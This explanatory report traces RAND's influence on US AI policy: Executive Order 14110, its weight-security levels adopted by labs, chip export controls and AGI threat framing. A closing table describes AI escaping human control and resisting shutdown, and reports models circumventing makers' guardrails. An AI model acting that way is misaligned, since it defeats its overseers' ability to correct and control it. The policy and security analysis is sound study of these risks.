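# RAND Global and Emerging Risks: its influence on US AI policy and its track record

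## What is the division, and did it shape the 2023 executive order on AI?

RAND Global and Emerging Risks is a division of RAND, an American nonprofit policy research organisation that has worked on national security since the 1940s. The division studies the largest-scale dangers, including advanced artificial intelligence (AI), biological threats, climate change and strategic competition between states. Jason Matheny, then RAND's president, told a Senate subcommittee that RAND managed four federally funded research centres, one for the Department of Homeland Security and three for the Department of Defense (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). RAND describes much of the research at the division's main AI centre as independently initiated and donor-supported. The division's donors include Coefficient Giving, the foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

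That main centre is the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (RAND CAST), under Sella Nevo. It covers the security of AI systems, the computing power they need and the use of AI in biology. RAND formed it in November 2025 by merging the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) with the Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats. A separate Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, under Joel Predd, studies artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Matan Chorev has run the division since March 2026, according to RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President* (2026). Jim Mitre, an earlier head, became RAND's chief research officer in January 2026 (RAND, 2026).

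Matheny became RAND's president in July 2022, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Jason Matheny*, after leading White House policy on technology and national security. He had earlier founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

It is harder to say when the division began. RAND calls TASP and the Meselson Center its "inaugural centers" but gives no founding date. Matheny and the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott testified to the Senate about AI in April and September 2023, respectively, and neither mentioned the division or TASP in his written testimony. Senator Ted Cruz later identified Alstott as director of a "Center for Technology and Security Policy", evidently a reordering of TASP's name. The April testimony can therefore be credited to RAND's leadership and the September testimony probably to TASP, but crediting either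 to the division by name would be a guess.

### Three grades of evidence

The weakest evidence of influence is resemblance, where someone at RAND recommended something and the government later did something similar. Documented help is stronger evidence, where a document or a person in a position to know confirms that RAND staff helped make the policy. The best evidence would show that without RAND the policy would have come later, been weaker, or never been made.

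An adviser's recommendations can resemble government policy without having influenced it. The adviser and the government may both have taken an idea from a third party, or a well-connected expert may have recommended what officials were already planning. The second possibility is plausible for RAND in 2023, because Matheny and Alstott had both recently worked on technology and national security in the White House. They knew the people and presumably some of the plans, but that is also why officials would have listened to them.

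### What Matheny and Alstott recommended

In April 2023 Matheny told the senators that the Department of Defense should take four sets of actions. They included using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make companies report large AI projects. He suggested thresholds of 1,000 AI chips for computing clusters, 10^27 bit operations for training runs, and 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for trained models. He also wanted cloud companies with defence contracts to verify their customers' identities before those customers trained large models, and he proposed controls on chip exports.

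Six months later, on 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.2, which rests on the same law, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups. Developers of the most powerful models had to report their training plans, who held the model weights (a trained model's learned numbers), how they protected them, and how the models did in "red-team" tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had.

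This is the closest match between the order and anything RAND people said in public. Matheny named the statute and the same objects of reporting half a year ahead, which is much more specific than proposing that companies report, an idea anyone might have had. The numbers are also closer than they look. Matheny counted bit operations, while the order set its threshold for models at 10^26 ordinary operations. At 16 bits per operation, a usual precision for training AI, that is 1.6 × 10^27 bit operations. But Matheny had addressed the Defense Department, whereas Biden gave the job to Commerce.

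*Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) went further. Alstott spoke on 19 September 2023, six weeks before the order, as a senior information scientist at RAND, with the usual disclaimer that the opinions were his own. His six recommendations would have involved the government at every stage of a powerful model's development, from the chips to the release, and the last two dealt with laboratories that make DNA to order. The table compares each recommendation with section 4 of the order, which covers safety and security and is where Cruz located most of RAND's work.

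| Alstott's recommendation | What section 4 of the order provided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clusters of, for example, more than 10,000 advanced chips: report them to the government, secure them, and verify customers who run very large computations | Owners report clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. Commerce proposes rules making cloud firms report foreigners' large training runs and making foreign resellers verify foreign customers. No duty to secure a cluster | Partly adopted |
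| 2. Compulsory security procedures against theft and leaks, for models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers report what protections they have. No minimum standard | Absent (disclosure only) |
| 3. Independent assessment before, during and after training, with power to hold a model back | Developers report red-team results. No compulsory outside assessment and no power to stop a release | Absent (disclosure only) |
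| 4. A safe harbour in which companies and government can share safety and security problems | No such protection | Absent |
| 5. Know-your-customer rules for sellers of DNA synthesis services and machines | A framework to encourage screening, including of customers; recipients of federal life-science funding must buy from suppliers that follow it | Partly adopted |
| 6. Compulsory screening of synthetic genetic material above, for example, 50 base pairs | The same framework and funding condition, with technical standards to follow. No length threshold | Partly adopted |

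Section 4 of the order contains none of these six recommendations in full, and it omits three entirely unless disclosure counts as a weaker form of the second and third. Cruz was therefore wrong to write in September 2024 that the order "captures all six." The footnote for that claim cites the testimony and the entire order, without identifying a provision for any of the six.

The third recommendation would have changed the most. Alstott compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches: a model that failed could be "held for further development" until its makers fixed the problem. At the hearing, he described it more simply as giving a model "a green light or a red light" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). Nothing in section 4 of the order lets the government block a model. Biden told the National Institute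 of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write testing guidelines and the Energy Department to build evaluation tools. He told the Secretary of Homeland Security to study whether AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and to recommend ways of regulating such models. These steps were preparations for a licensing system that somebody might have built later. Until NIST issued its guidelines, a company only had to hand over the results of any tests it had chosen to run on certain listed dangers.

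Much the same happened to the security procedures. Alstott had asked for a duty to protect the models, but section 4.2 only required developers to tell the Commerce Department how they protected them. A developer whose weights sat on a badly protected server could comply by saying so, though having to report this presumably gave it some incentive to improve. The nearest thing to the safe harbour in section 4 was an advisory board on AI safety and security at Homeland Security, with members from industry, which was to advise on incident response among other matters, but a company gained no legal protection by telling the board about a flaw.

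The number 10^26 appears in both Alstott's testimony and the order, but this may not mean that the order took it from him. Alstott proposed it as a threshold for compulsory security, while the order uses it to decide who has to report. He also said only that it "could be" the threshold, and described it as "several times larger than any AI system made before". Two people looking for a round number just above the state of the art might well choose the same power of ten. The cluster thresholds differ. A leading AI chip of 2023 performed around 10^15 sixteen-bit operations per second, so the order's threshold of 10^20 corresponds to something like 100,000 chips, ten times Alstott's example. The order also sets a lower limit of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which neither Alstott nor Matheny had mentioned in his testimony. These details were not copied from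 RAND's public testimony, though they could have come from private drafts by RAND or anyone else.

### Who wrote the order?

There is stronger evidence than resemblance that RAND helped draft the order, but it is second-hand. Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024 to demand an account of RAND's part. According to his letter, Matheny had "openly admitted", days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had assisted the White House in drafting it. A RAND spokesperson then described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz contrasted this with a December 2023 Politico report. By his account, it found that RAND's "senior information scientist" and other RAND personnel had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. Alstott had used the title "senior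 information scientist" at the Senate.

A year later, when Trump was back in office and the order was no longer in force, RAND gave another account. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* presented Matheny as a possible obstacle to Trump's AI agenda. A RAND spokesperson told Fox News Digital that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, and that policymakers had asked RAND's researchers for help with it and the researchers had supplied "technical expertise and analysis".

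These statements conflict less than they seem to, because RAND could have assisted the White House without its president personally doing so. It remains disputed whether RAND provided expertise on request or substantial drafts. Cruz was arguing that outside interests had captured Biden's AI policy, so he had reason to overstate RAND's role. He also read the order loosely, writing that it let officials monitor every company even considering an AI model, although Alstott estimated that the interim threshold for models in general was above anything yet built. RAND in 2025 was dealing with an administration that despised the order, so it had reason to understate its role. But in every account, including the most modest, RAND people helped with Executive Order 14110, and that help is documented.

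Going further would require the drafts, which Cruz requested. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* lists his five requests, which included all RAND's meetings with federal employees between June and November 2023 and all documents and research that RAND had provided to the government since January 2021. With these, one could compare RAND's wording with the final text and see what officials kept. The comparison still would not show what officials would have written on their own.

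Matheny's influence is distinct from RAND's. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported, from documents released under the Freedom of Information Act, that Matheny hired Ben Buchanan from CSET while serving in the White House between March 2021 and June 2022, and assigned him to work on the administration's AI policies. Buchanan told the newspaper that he answered only to Biden and the senior White House staff. If Matheny's thinking reached the order through people he had hired, it did so without passing through RAND, though his hiring would also have made the White House more open to RAND.

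### Who else wanted these things?

Several other people made similar proposals, some of them while appearing alongside Alstott. Gregory Allen (2023), a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave his own views in *Advanced Technology*. He called for licensing the most advanced models and for know-your-customer duties on the cloud companies that support them. His licensing proposal was at least as ambitious as Alstott's, and the White House adopted neither.

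The third witness, Dewey Murdick (2023), argued in *Written testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick* that every company selling synthetic DNA should be required to conduct screening. He noted that the Department of Health and Human Services had published voluntary screening guidance in 2010. He also recommended voluntary and mandatory reporting of AI incidents, and support for outside auditors and red teams. Murdick ran CSET, the centre Matheny had founded, so his agreement with RAND is not fully independent.

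But Murdick disagreed with Alstott about the reason for hurrying. Alstott told the senators that existing AI could help terrorists cause a pandemic. Asked how large that risk was, he said RAND was still running an experiment that compared how well teams with and without AI could plan a biological attack, and that he could not comment on interim results. Murdick thought recent coverage might exaggerate the danger, since someone bent on harm could already find much of the same information online, and that controls should focus on the physical materials. Both men supported DNA screening despite their different estimates of the threat, which suggests that the proposal did not depend on RAND's estimate.

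The senators had heard much of this before. In his opening remarks, before any witness spoke, Mitt Romney listed ideas then under discussion: having experts test new models before release, creating a new federal agency, and tracking who had powerful chips. He was not sure that tracking chips was realistic.

The order's text also shows older sources. Its rules on foreign cloud customers build on Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. Its DNA framework was to incorporate existing government guidance where appropriate. That leaves the combination of compulsory reporting, the Defense Production Act and a threshold in computing power as RAND's most distinctive public contribution. Neither Allen nor Murdick attached a computing threshold to his proposals. If RAND changed the order, it most likely did so here, and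 the drafts of this part would be worth reading, though nobody has shown that the order would have lacked this combination without RAND.

### The revocation and what survived it

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, along with many of Biden's other orders. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* places the revocation in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148. Three days later, he signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, according to Briefing Papers' *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025). Section 5 of that order (Federal Register, 2025) directed three White House advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order. The instruction to make developers report, which was the part of Biden's order most like RAND's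 advice, had lasted less than fifteen months.

Government testing of AI models continued after the executive order ended. The Biden-era AI Safety Institute, which section 4 does not mention, remained in the Commerce Department and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Fortune (2026) called the administration's turn towards oversight that month a "head-spinning policy pirouette" and attributed it to national security concerns. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that staff at the department's AI safety centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to the White House.

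On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own AI security order, number 14409 according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still boasted of eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the new order but complained that the administration was redoing what it had "hastily dismantled", according to AP's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) interprets the order and a national security memorandum of 6 June as a more custodial stance.

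It brings the government closer to Alstott's third recommendation than section 4 did, because it lets officials test an advanced model before its release, but the testing is voluntary. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, got the testing window cut to 30 days, while others had pushed to make testing compulsory. A clause in the order also rules out reading the section as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

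## Has its work changed how AI laboratories protect their models?

Executive Order 14110 stopped well short of the compulsory security that Alstott had asked for in 2023. RAND continued to work out what such security would involve, publishing an interim version of *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2023 and the final report in May 2024 (RAND, 2024). Google and Anthropic now refer to the report's five security levels in their safety policies, so RAND has clearly changed how laboratories describe the problem, though it is much less clear whether RAND has made any model harder to steal.

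RAND concentrated on weights because most of the money spent building a model goes into producing them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but a thief with the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model, and can do so without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Weights are also easier to guard than ideas because the files are terabytes in size and few people need full read access to them.

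### How RAND arrived at the levels

Nevo and five co-authors, one of them from the security firm Pattern Labs, interviewed 32 experts according to their methods chapter, or 31 according to their conclusion. The list of 32 includes six national security officials, six people from the security industry, two insider-threat specialists, 14 senior staff of leading AI companies and four former employees of such companies. More than half therefore worked, or had worked, in the industry that RAND was advising.

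RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, then listed 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine groups. Four groups cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five cover attacks specific to AI; eavesdropping and access to isolated networks; physical intrusion; compromised suppliers; and bribing, blackmailing or planting staff. RAND found a real case of most of the 38 methods. It relied on what experts said for some of the newer AI attacks and for a few state techniques with no public record.

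The experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how likely one operation by each class of attacker was to succeed against an ordinary technology company. These scores are less precise than they look, because most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. RAND describes them as a "center of mass" of opinion, not as averages. RAND assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it was meant to stop.

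| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Multifactor authentication, regular updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
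| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights in use, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware, eight layers |

An SL3 laboratory should probably be able to stop an angry engineer from stealing model weights, or a criminal gang that has stolen the engineer's password. The engineer can use the model only through software that makes copying difficult and needs a colleague's approval for sensitive operations, and the laboratory monitors for unusual behaviour.

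A company at SL3 should not expect to stop a leading intelligence agency, because the SL3 interface is software and the agency may know of software flaws that nobody else knows about. RAND's SL4 therefore does not rely on software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. If a physical device limits data leaving the building to one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte takes eleven and a half days, even for an attacker who controls every computer inside. SL5 also disconnects the weights from the outside world except where the company needs them to serve customers. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

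The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a laboratory must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. The upper levels deserve less confidence than the lower ones because they are compromises between people who disagreed about the basics.

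### What the laboratories have promised

In September 2023, before RAND's final report came out, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities. RAND wrote its security levels to fit such policies and offered them as a "rough blueprint" for the security part. It also thanked Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, for his contribution. Influence ran in both directions, so it is hard to credit RAND with everything in Anthropic's policy that resembles RAND's advice.

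In October 2024 Anthropic listed the controls it planned for ASL-3, its third tier of safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). They included requiring several people to approve access to model weights, planting decoy files to trap intruders, keeping an inventory of software and sweeping for hidden devices. RAND's SL3 has all four, but Anthropic did not name RAND in its list, and security teams elsewhere use similar measures. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 must withstand, whereas RAND's SL3 is partly about insiders.

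Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from July 2026, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. This is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic itself plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to fund ambitious security research. It also promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained.

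Anthropic's new policy is weaker than the one it replaced. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the old policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. To explain the change, it also cited RAND's judgment that robust protection against states was not currently possible, which RAND had meant as a reason to start working on such protection early.

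Google uses the scale most explicitly. Google DeepMind (2025) began recommending a security level for each dangerous capability in February of that year. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adopts RAND's "security goals and principles", "rather than the benchmarks", which means Google accepts RAND's account of whom each level should keep out but not its list of measures. Google can cite RAND in support, because RAND described the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

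Google recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for models that could replace any of its teams working on AI capabilities. It adds that the whole field must adopt SL4. For models that could help people build weapons, mount cyberattacks or manipulate others on a large scale, it recommends "Security Level 2+", its own addition to RAND's scale. Google may proceed with security below any of these levels if it judges that security adequate, for example because competitors protect similar models no better, or if it thinks the benefits of releasing the weights exceed the risks. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the higher standard but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

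RAND may have influenced Google's change from SL2 to SL2+. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* had criticised Google's 2025 version for planning only SL2 for models that could help cause mass casualties, which would leave them open to criminal syndicates and insiders. SL2+ adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These roughly address the gap Nevo identified, though Google has not said that it made the change because of his criticism.

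OpenAI instead describes its security in terms of general commercial standards. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out a programme aligned with ISO 27001 and related international standards, with SOC 2 audits of its controls. Neither the standards nor the audits show whether the company could protect its model weights from an attack by a criminal syndicate or a state. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI had promised not to deploy highly capable models until it had sufficiently minimised the risks. Nevo objected that the company had not committed to any concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism more likely. OpenAI was rewriting that framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

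The European Union came close to making RAND's SL3 security goal a minimum in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The third draft included that minimum, but under the final code of July 2025, each company defines the attackers it aims to stop, who must include insiders and non-state outside attackers. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, changed its template for company safety frameworks to match. OpenAI wrote its 2026 framework partly to satisfy the code, so it would presumably have had to address SL3 if the minimum had survived.

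### What level have they reached?

The best public estimate of the laboratories' security is one person's opinion. In *Security*, a talk in May 2025, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have begun on parts of SL4, and that some remained far lower (Thiergart, 2025). She was well placed to guess because she co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with laboratories on their security, but she said that none of this was publicly stated anywhere. Her estimate also predates the 2026 policies of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

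Measuring a laboratory's security level is difficult even with access. The level describes which attackers would probably fail, and a laboratory cannot observe whether thefts that nobody attempted would have succeeded. A successful test attack shows that the laboratory is below the level, but a failed one does not show that other attackers would fail too. RAND points out that intrusions by states often go unnoticed for years. An auditor could check RAND's recommended measures one by one, but those measures are the part of RAND's work that Google declined to adopt.

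For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), RAND and several partners asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what AI security most needed. The interviewees ranked protocols for auditing AI companies, which the field still had to develop, seventh in importance. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which helped design the interviews, sells such audits, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. The gap in auditing does exist, however. Anthropic, for example, promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it has followed its policy's procedures, not of whether its security works.

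RAND has also studied who might enforce a standard. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and drew up four options for AI:

- Congress could make standards compulsory for developers of high-risk models, with inspections, government test attacks and penalties.
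- The government could require security only from companies that sell AI to it.
- The industry could certify its own members.
- Companies could regulate themselves and cooperate with the government on particular problems, such as vetting staff.

The compulsory regime would give the most security and put the heaviest burden on companies, and self-regulation would do the reverse. Mitch and colleagues say the choice between them depends on how dangerous one expects AI to become, which is a more cautious position than Alstott took before the Senate.

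### Could anyone reach SL5?

The most detailed attempt to turn RAND's top security level into requirements comes from outside RAND. It is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), a preliminary draft dated March 2026 that appeared more widely in May. They credit RAND with the term SL5 and plan against the same kind of attacker, a state-backed team equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They thank OpenAI's head of security, a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency (NSA) and Clinton, among others, but this does not imply endorsement.

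RAND covered the theft of weights, while the draft by Thiergart and colleagues also aims to protect research, software and data, and to prevent sabotage. It would put a laboratory's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. The weights would sit in smaller enclaves within that network, each inside one building, with physical limits on how fast data could leave. Larger transfers would travel on encrypted drives. The buildings would follow government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, and nobody could be alone in the most sensitive areas. The draft takes the form of additions to an existing catalogue of controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, so organisations that already use the catalogue can see what is new.

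The draft aims to give laboratories the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so that they could activate it within six months of deciding to. It starts with buildings and chips because those take years to design. Current AI chips fall short. For example, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell depends on a separate processor, and commercial designs do not account for physical attacks. The drafters also do not know whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned training data or secure long-distance links between enclaves against attack by a state. Without secure links, training one model across several sites may be impossible.

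They leave open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without the government. Nevo thinks a highly secure AI data centre is unlikely without federal support, because companies bear only part of the harm from a theft and would fall behind competitors that spend less on security. He proposes that the White House lead a two- to three-year programme, starting with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that would run models but not train large ones from scratch. Full-scale, government-owned centres would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. Agencies including the NSA would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them. Nevo argues that developing these security tools would not itself slow AI progress, since laboratories need not use them all at once.

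Reaching the higher security levels would be expensive. Thiergart, who wants SL5, said that the secrecy rules of government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity prohibitively, that American security clearances take too long, and that engineers would refuse to move to remote data centres. Many of those engineers are not US citizens. She was unsure whether a laboratory at SL5 could keep running its models at all. Google cites "costs to innovation" as a reason not to go above SL2+ for models that help with cyberattacks. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what SL5 would cost. For comparison, Constantin reports that one recent measure at OpenAI, monitoring introduced around the time of the Hugging Face breach, adds about 20% in computing overhead.

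Even perfect protection of a model's weights would not protect the methods used to make them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended RAND's scale to these methods and identified 44 ways of stealing them. They note that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year. People can pass on such valuable ideas in conversation, so the main defence is to divide up knowledge so that few people have all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think laboratories could begin on the first three levels now, but the top two could mean restricting researchers' travel and communication. This is where security conflicts most directly with open research, and they leave each organisation to decide which ideas justify the restrictions.

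The US government has contributed to this work more visibly than it has used it. RAND interviewed national security officials for the 2024 report and thanked Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser to Biden. Government specialists also took part in the SL5 Task Force. Federal agencies could require one of the levels in a contract or regulation, but Nevo's proposal treats any such requirement as a future possibility.

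## What has it changed in chip export controls and in thinking about AGI, under Biden and under Trump?

Export controls are legally binding, unlike the security levels RAND proposes for laboratories, and the government imposed the most important controls without RAND. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's access to the chips needed to train advanced AI. Matheny had left the White House in June and had run RAND for about three months. If he had worked on the idea as an official, the credit belongs to the White House. Semafor, as cited by the Washington Examiner, called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the Biden administration's chip restrictions. Matheny had hired Buchanan at the White House, but Buchanan came from Georgetown, not RAND.

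In April 2023, when the controls were six months old, Matheny urged senators to keep strong controls on leading-edge chips and the equipment for making them. He also made two newer suggestions, that the government license harmless uses of chips "that can be remotely throttled if need be" and that it fund research into controls inside the chips that would stop anyone from developing a large model without security safeguards.

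### A licence inside the chip

RAND developed this idea in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, an 81-page working paper by Gabriel Kulp, Lennart Heim and five colleagues, published in January 2024. Its abstract, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, covers what such mechanisms could do for export policy, who might attack them and how to protect them. The subtitle proposes ways to exempt chips from export controls, because a chip that enforces the rules itself is safer to sell.

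One such mechanism is offline licensing. The chip needs a valid digital licence, a small file that the manufacturer or a regulator has signed cryptographically. After checking the signature, the chip runs for a limited time or amount of computation, then stops or slows down until its owner loads a new licence. The owner can do this without connecting the chip to the internet, hence "offline". A smuggled chip would soon be useless, since nobody would renew its licence. The paper's other mechanism, the "fixed set", lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with a predetermined group of other chips, so buyers cannot combine many small purchases into one large training cluster.

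A related idea is to have chips report their location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that this would let owners prove cheaply that they had not passed their chips to a banned buyer.

The person the chip is supposed to restrain has physical possession of it, and may have years to work on it and the resources of a state. struct (2024), a technical blog, compared RAND's proposal to digital rights management, the copy protection on films and games. That comparison is discouraging because people have broken a great deal of copy protection. The scheme could still be useful without making smuggling impossible. It would help if unlocking each chip cost more than the chip was worth, but a method that unlocked every chip at once would defeat the scheme.

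RAND can claim less credit for the idea than Matheny's early testimony might suggest. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, attributes offline licensing both to Kulp and colleagues and to a separate group, Aarne and colleagues, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Petrie also notes that BIS had asked for technical proposals to support its controls, so RAND was responding to a request officials had already made. By December 2024 CNAS (2024) was recommending that the Commerce Department exempt chips with certain security features from new restrictions, which is much the same as RAND's proposal.

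### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, Biden's officials issued a rule that revised the controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes three tiers of countries. Close allies in the first tier could buy chips almost freely, countries in the second faced strict caps, and those in the third got none. The caps were meant to leave fewer spare chips that could reach China. CSIS calls this an admission that the government could not police every buyer.

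Hardware mechanisms address the same weakness. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that if chips' locations could be verified, there would be less reason to cap sales to countries that are neither allies nor adversaries. The rule relied on caps, which is some evidence against the idea that RAND's chip work shaped it. But the mechanisms were not ready, and officials may have liked the idea without being able to use it.

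RAND published Heim's analysis, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, on 14 January 2025. He explains in its opening, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND Perspectives on AI Safety and Governance*, that the rule uses computing power as leverage over how AI spreads around the world and positions cloud companies from first-tier countries to lead. The government had already issued the rule, so the analysis cannot have shaped it. Heim and his colleagues could have influenced officials earlier, through papers or private advice, but no evidence of this comparable to the statements about Executive Order 14110 has come to light. A footnote to RAND in the rule would show only that its drafters had read RAND's work.

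The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, days before companies had to comply with most of it. As a result, Heim's expectation about cloud companies was never tested.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told officials to explore location verification for advanced chips. This was the closest his administration came to RAND's hardware proposals, but the plan did not commit anyone to adopting verification, and CNAS had wanted similar measures. But in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case in January 2026. Matheny had also wanted to license some sales, but only if someone could throttle the chips afterwards.

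### Did the controls do what RAND hoped?

Matheny's 2023 testimony, which listed strong chip controls as a way "to prevent bad actors from having access to advanced AI systems", can be tested against later events. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable reasoning model whose weights anybody could download. *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, says that R1 "dramatically lowered the barrier to AI diffusion globally" and that American policy swung from extreme confidence to creeping self-doubt within a week. Klare reports that by 2026 experts expected companies in China and elsewhere to match even the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model soon, if they had not already.

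The controls therefore failed as prevention. They may have caused a useful delay, but nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips. DeepSeek also trained the model underlying R1 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the 2022 limits and which American officials did not ban until October 2023. Matheny could fairly answer that he had asked for strong controls and that these had a loophole. But he had presented chip controls as a way to keep advanced AI from bad actors, and they cannot do that once a company in any country gives its model away.

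### Five problems

RAND's work on AGI starts with a more basic question than its work on chips, which is what the government should worry about. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd gave their answer in a February 2025 paper. Mitre presented it the following month to the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He asked what the government would do if a laboratory announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers. He said that AGI was plausible and that, although its timing was hotly debated, its consequences were large enough to plan for.

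The table sets his five problems beside the nearest developments in Klare's account of the following eighteen months.

| Problem | What Mitre thought could happen | Nearest development by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | Whoever gets AGI first gains a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that also disables the victim's means of striking back | Mythos proves highly proficient at finding flaws in existing code |
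| Systemic shifts | AGI alters the basis of military power, for example whether forces can still hide; states that adopt it well gain most | Trump orders national security agencies to speed up adoption |
| Empowered nonexperts | A "malicious mentor" explains to amateurs, step by step, how to make dangerous weapons | Experts expect abilities like those of Mythos to spread |
| Artificial entities | An AI escapes human control, acts for itself and resists being turned off | Advanced models circumvent the guardrails their makers imposed |
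| Instability | States race for AGI and misread one another, and the race itself leads to conflict | The White House describes AI as a race for "global dominance" |

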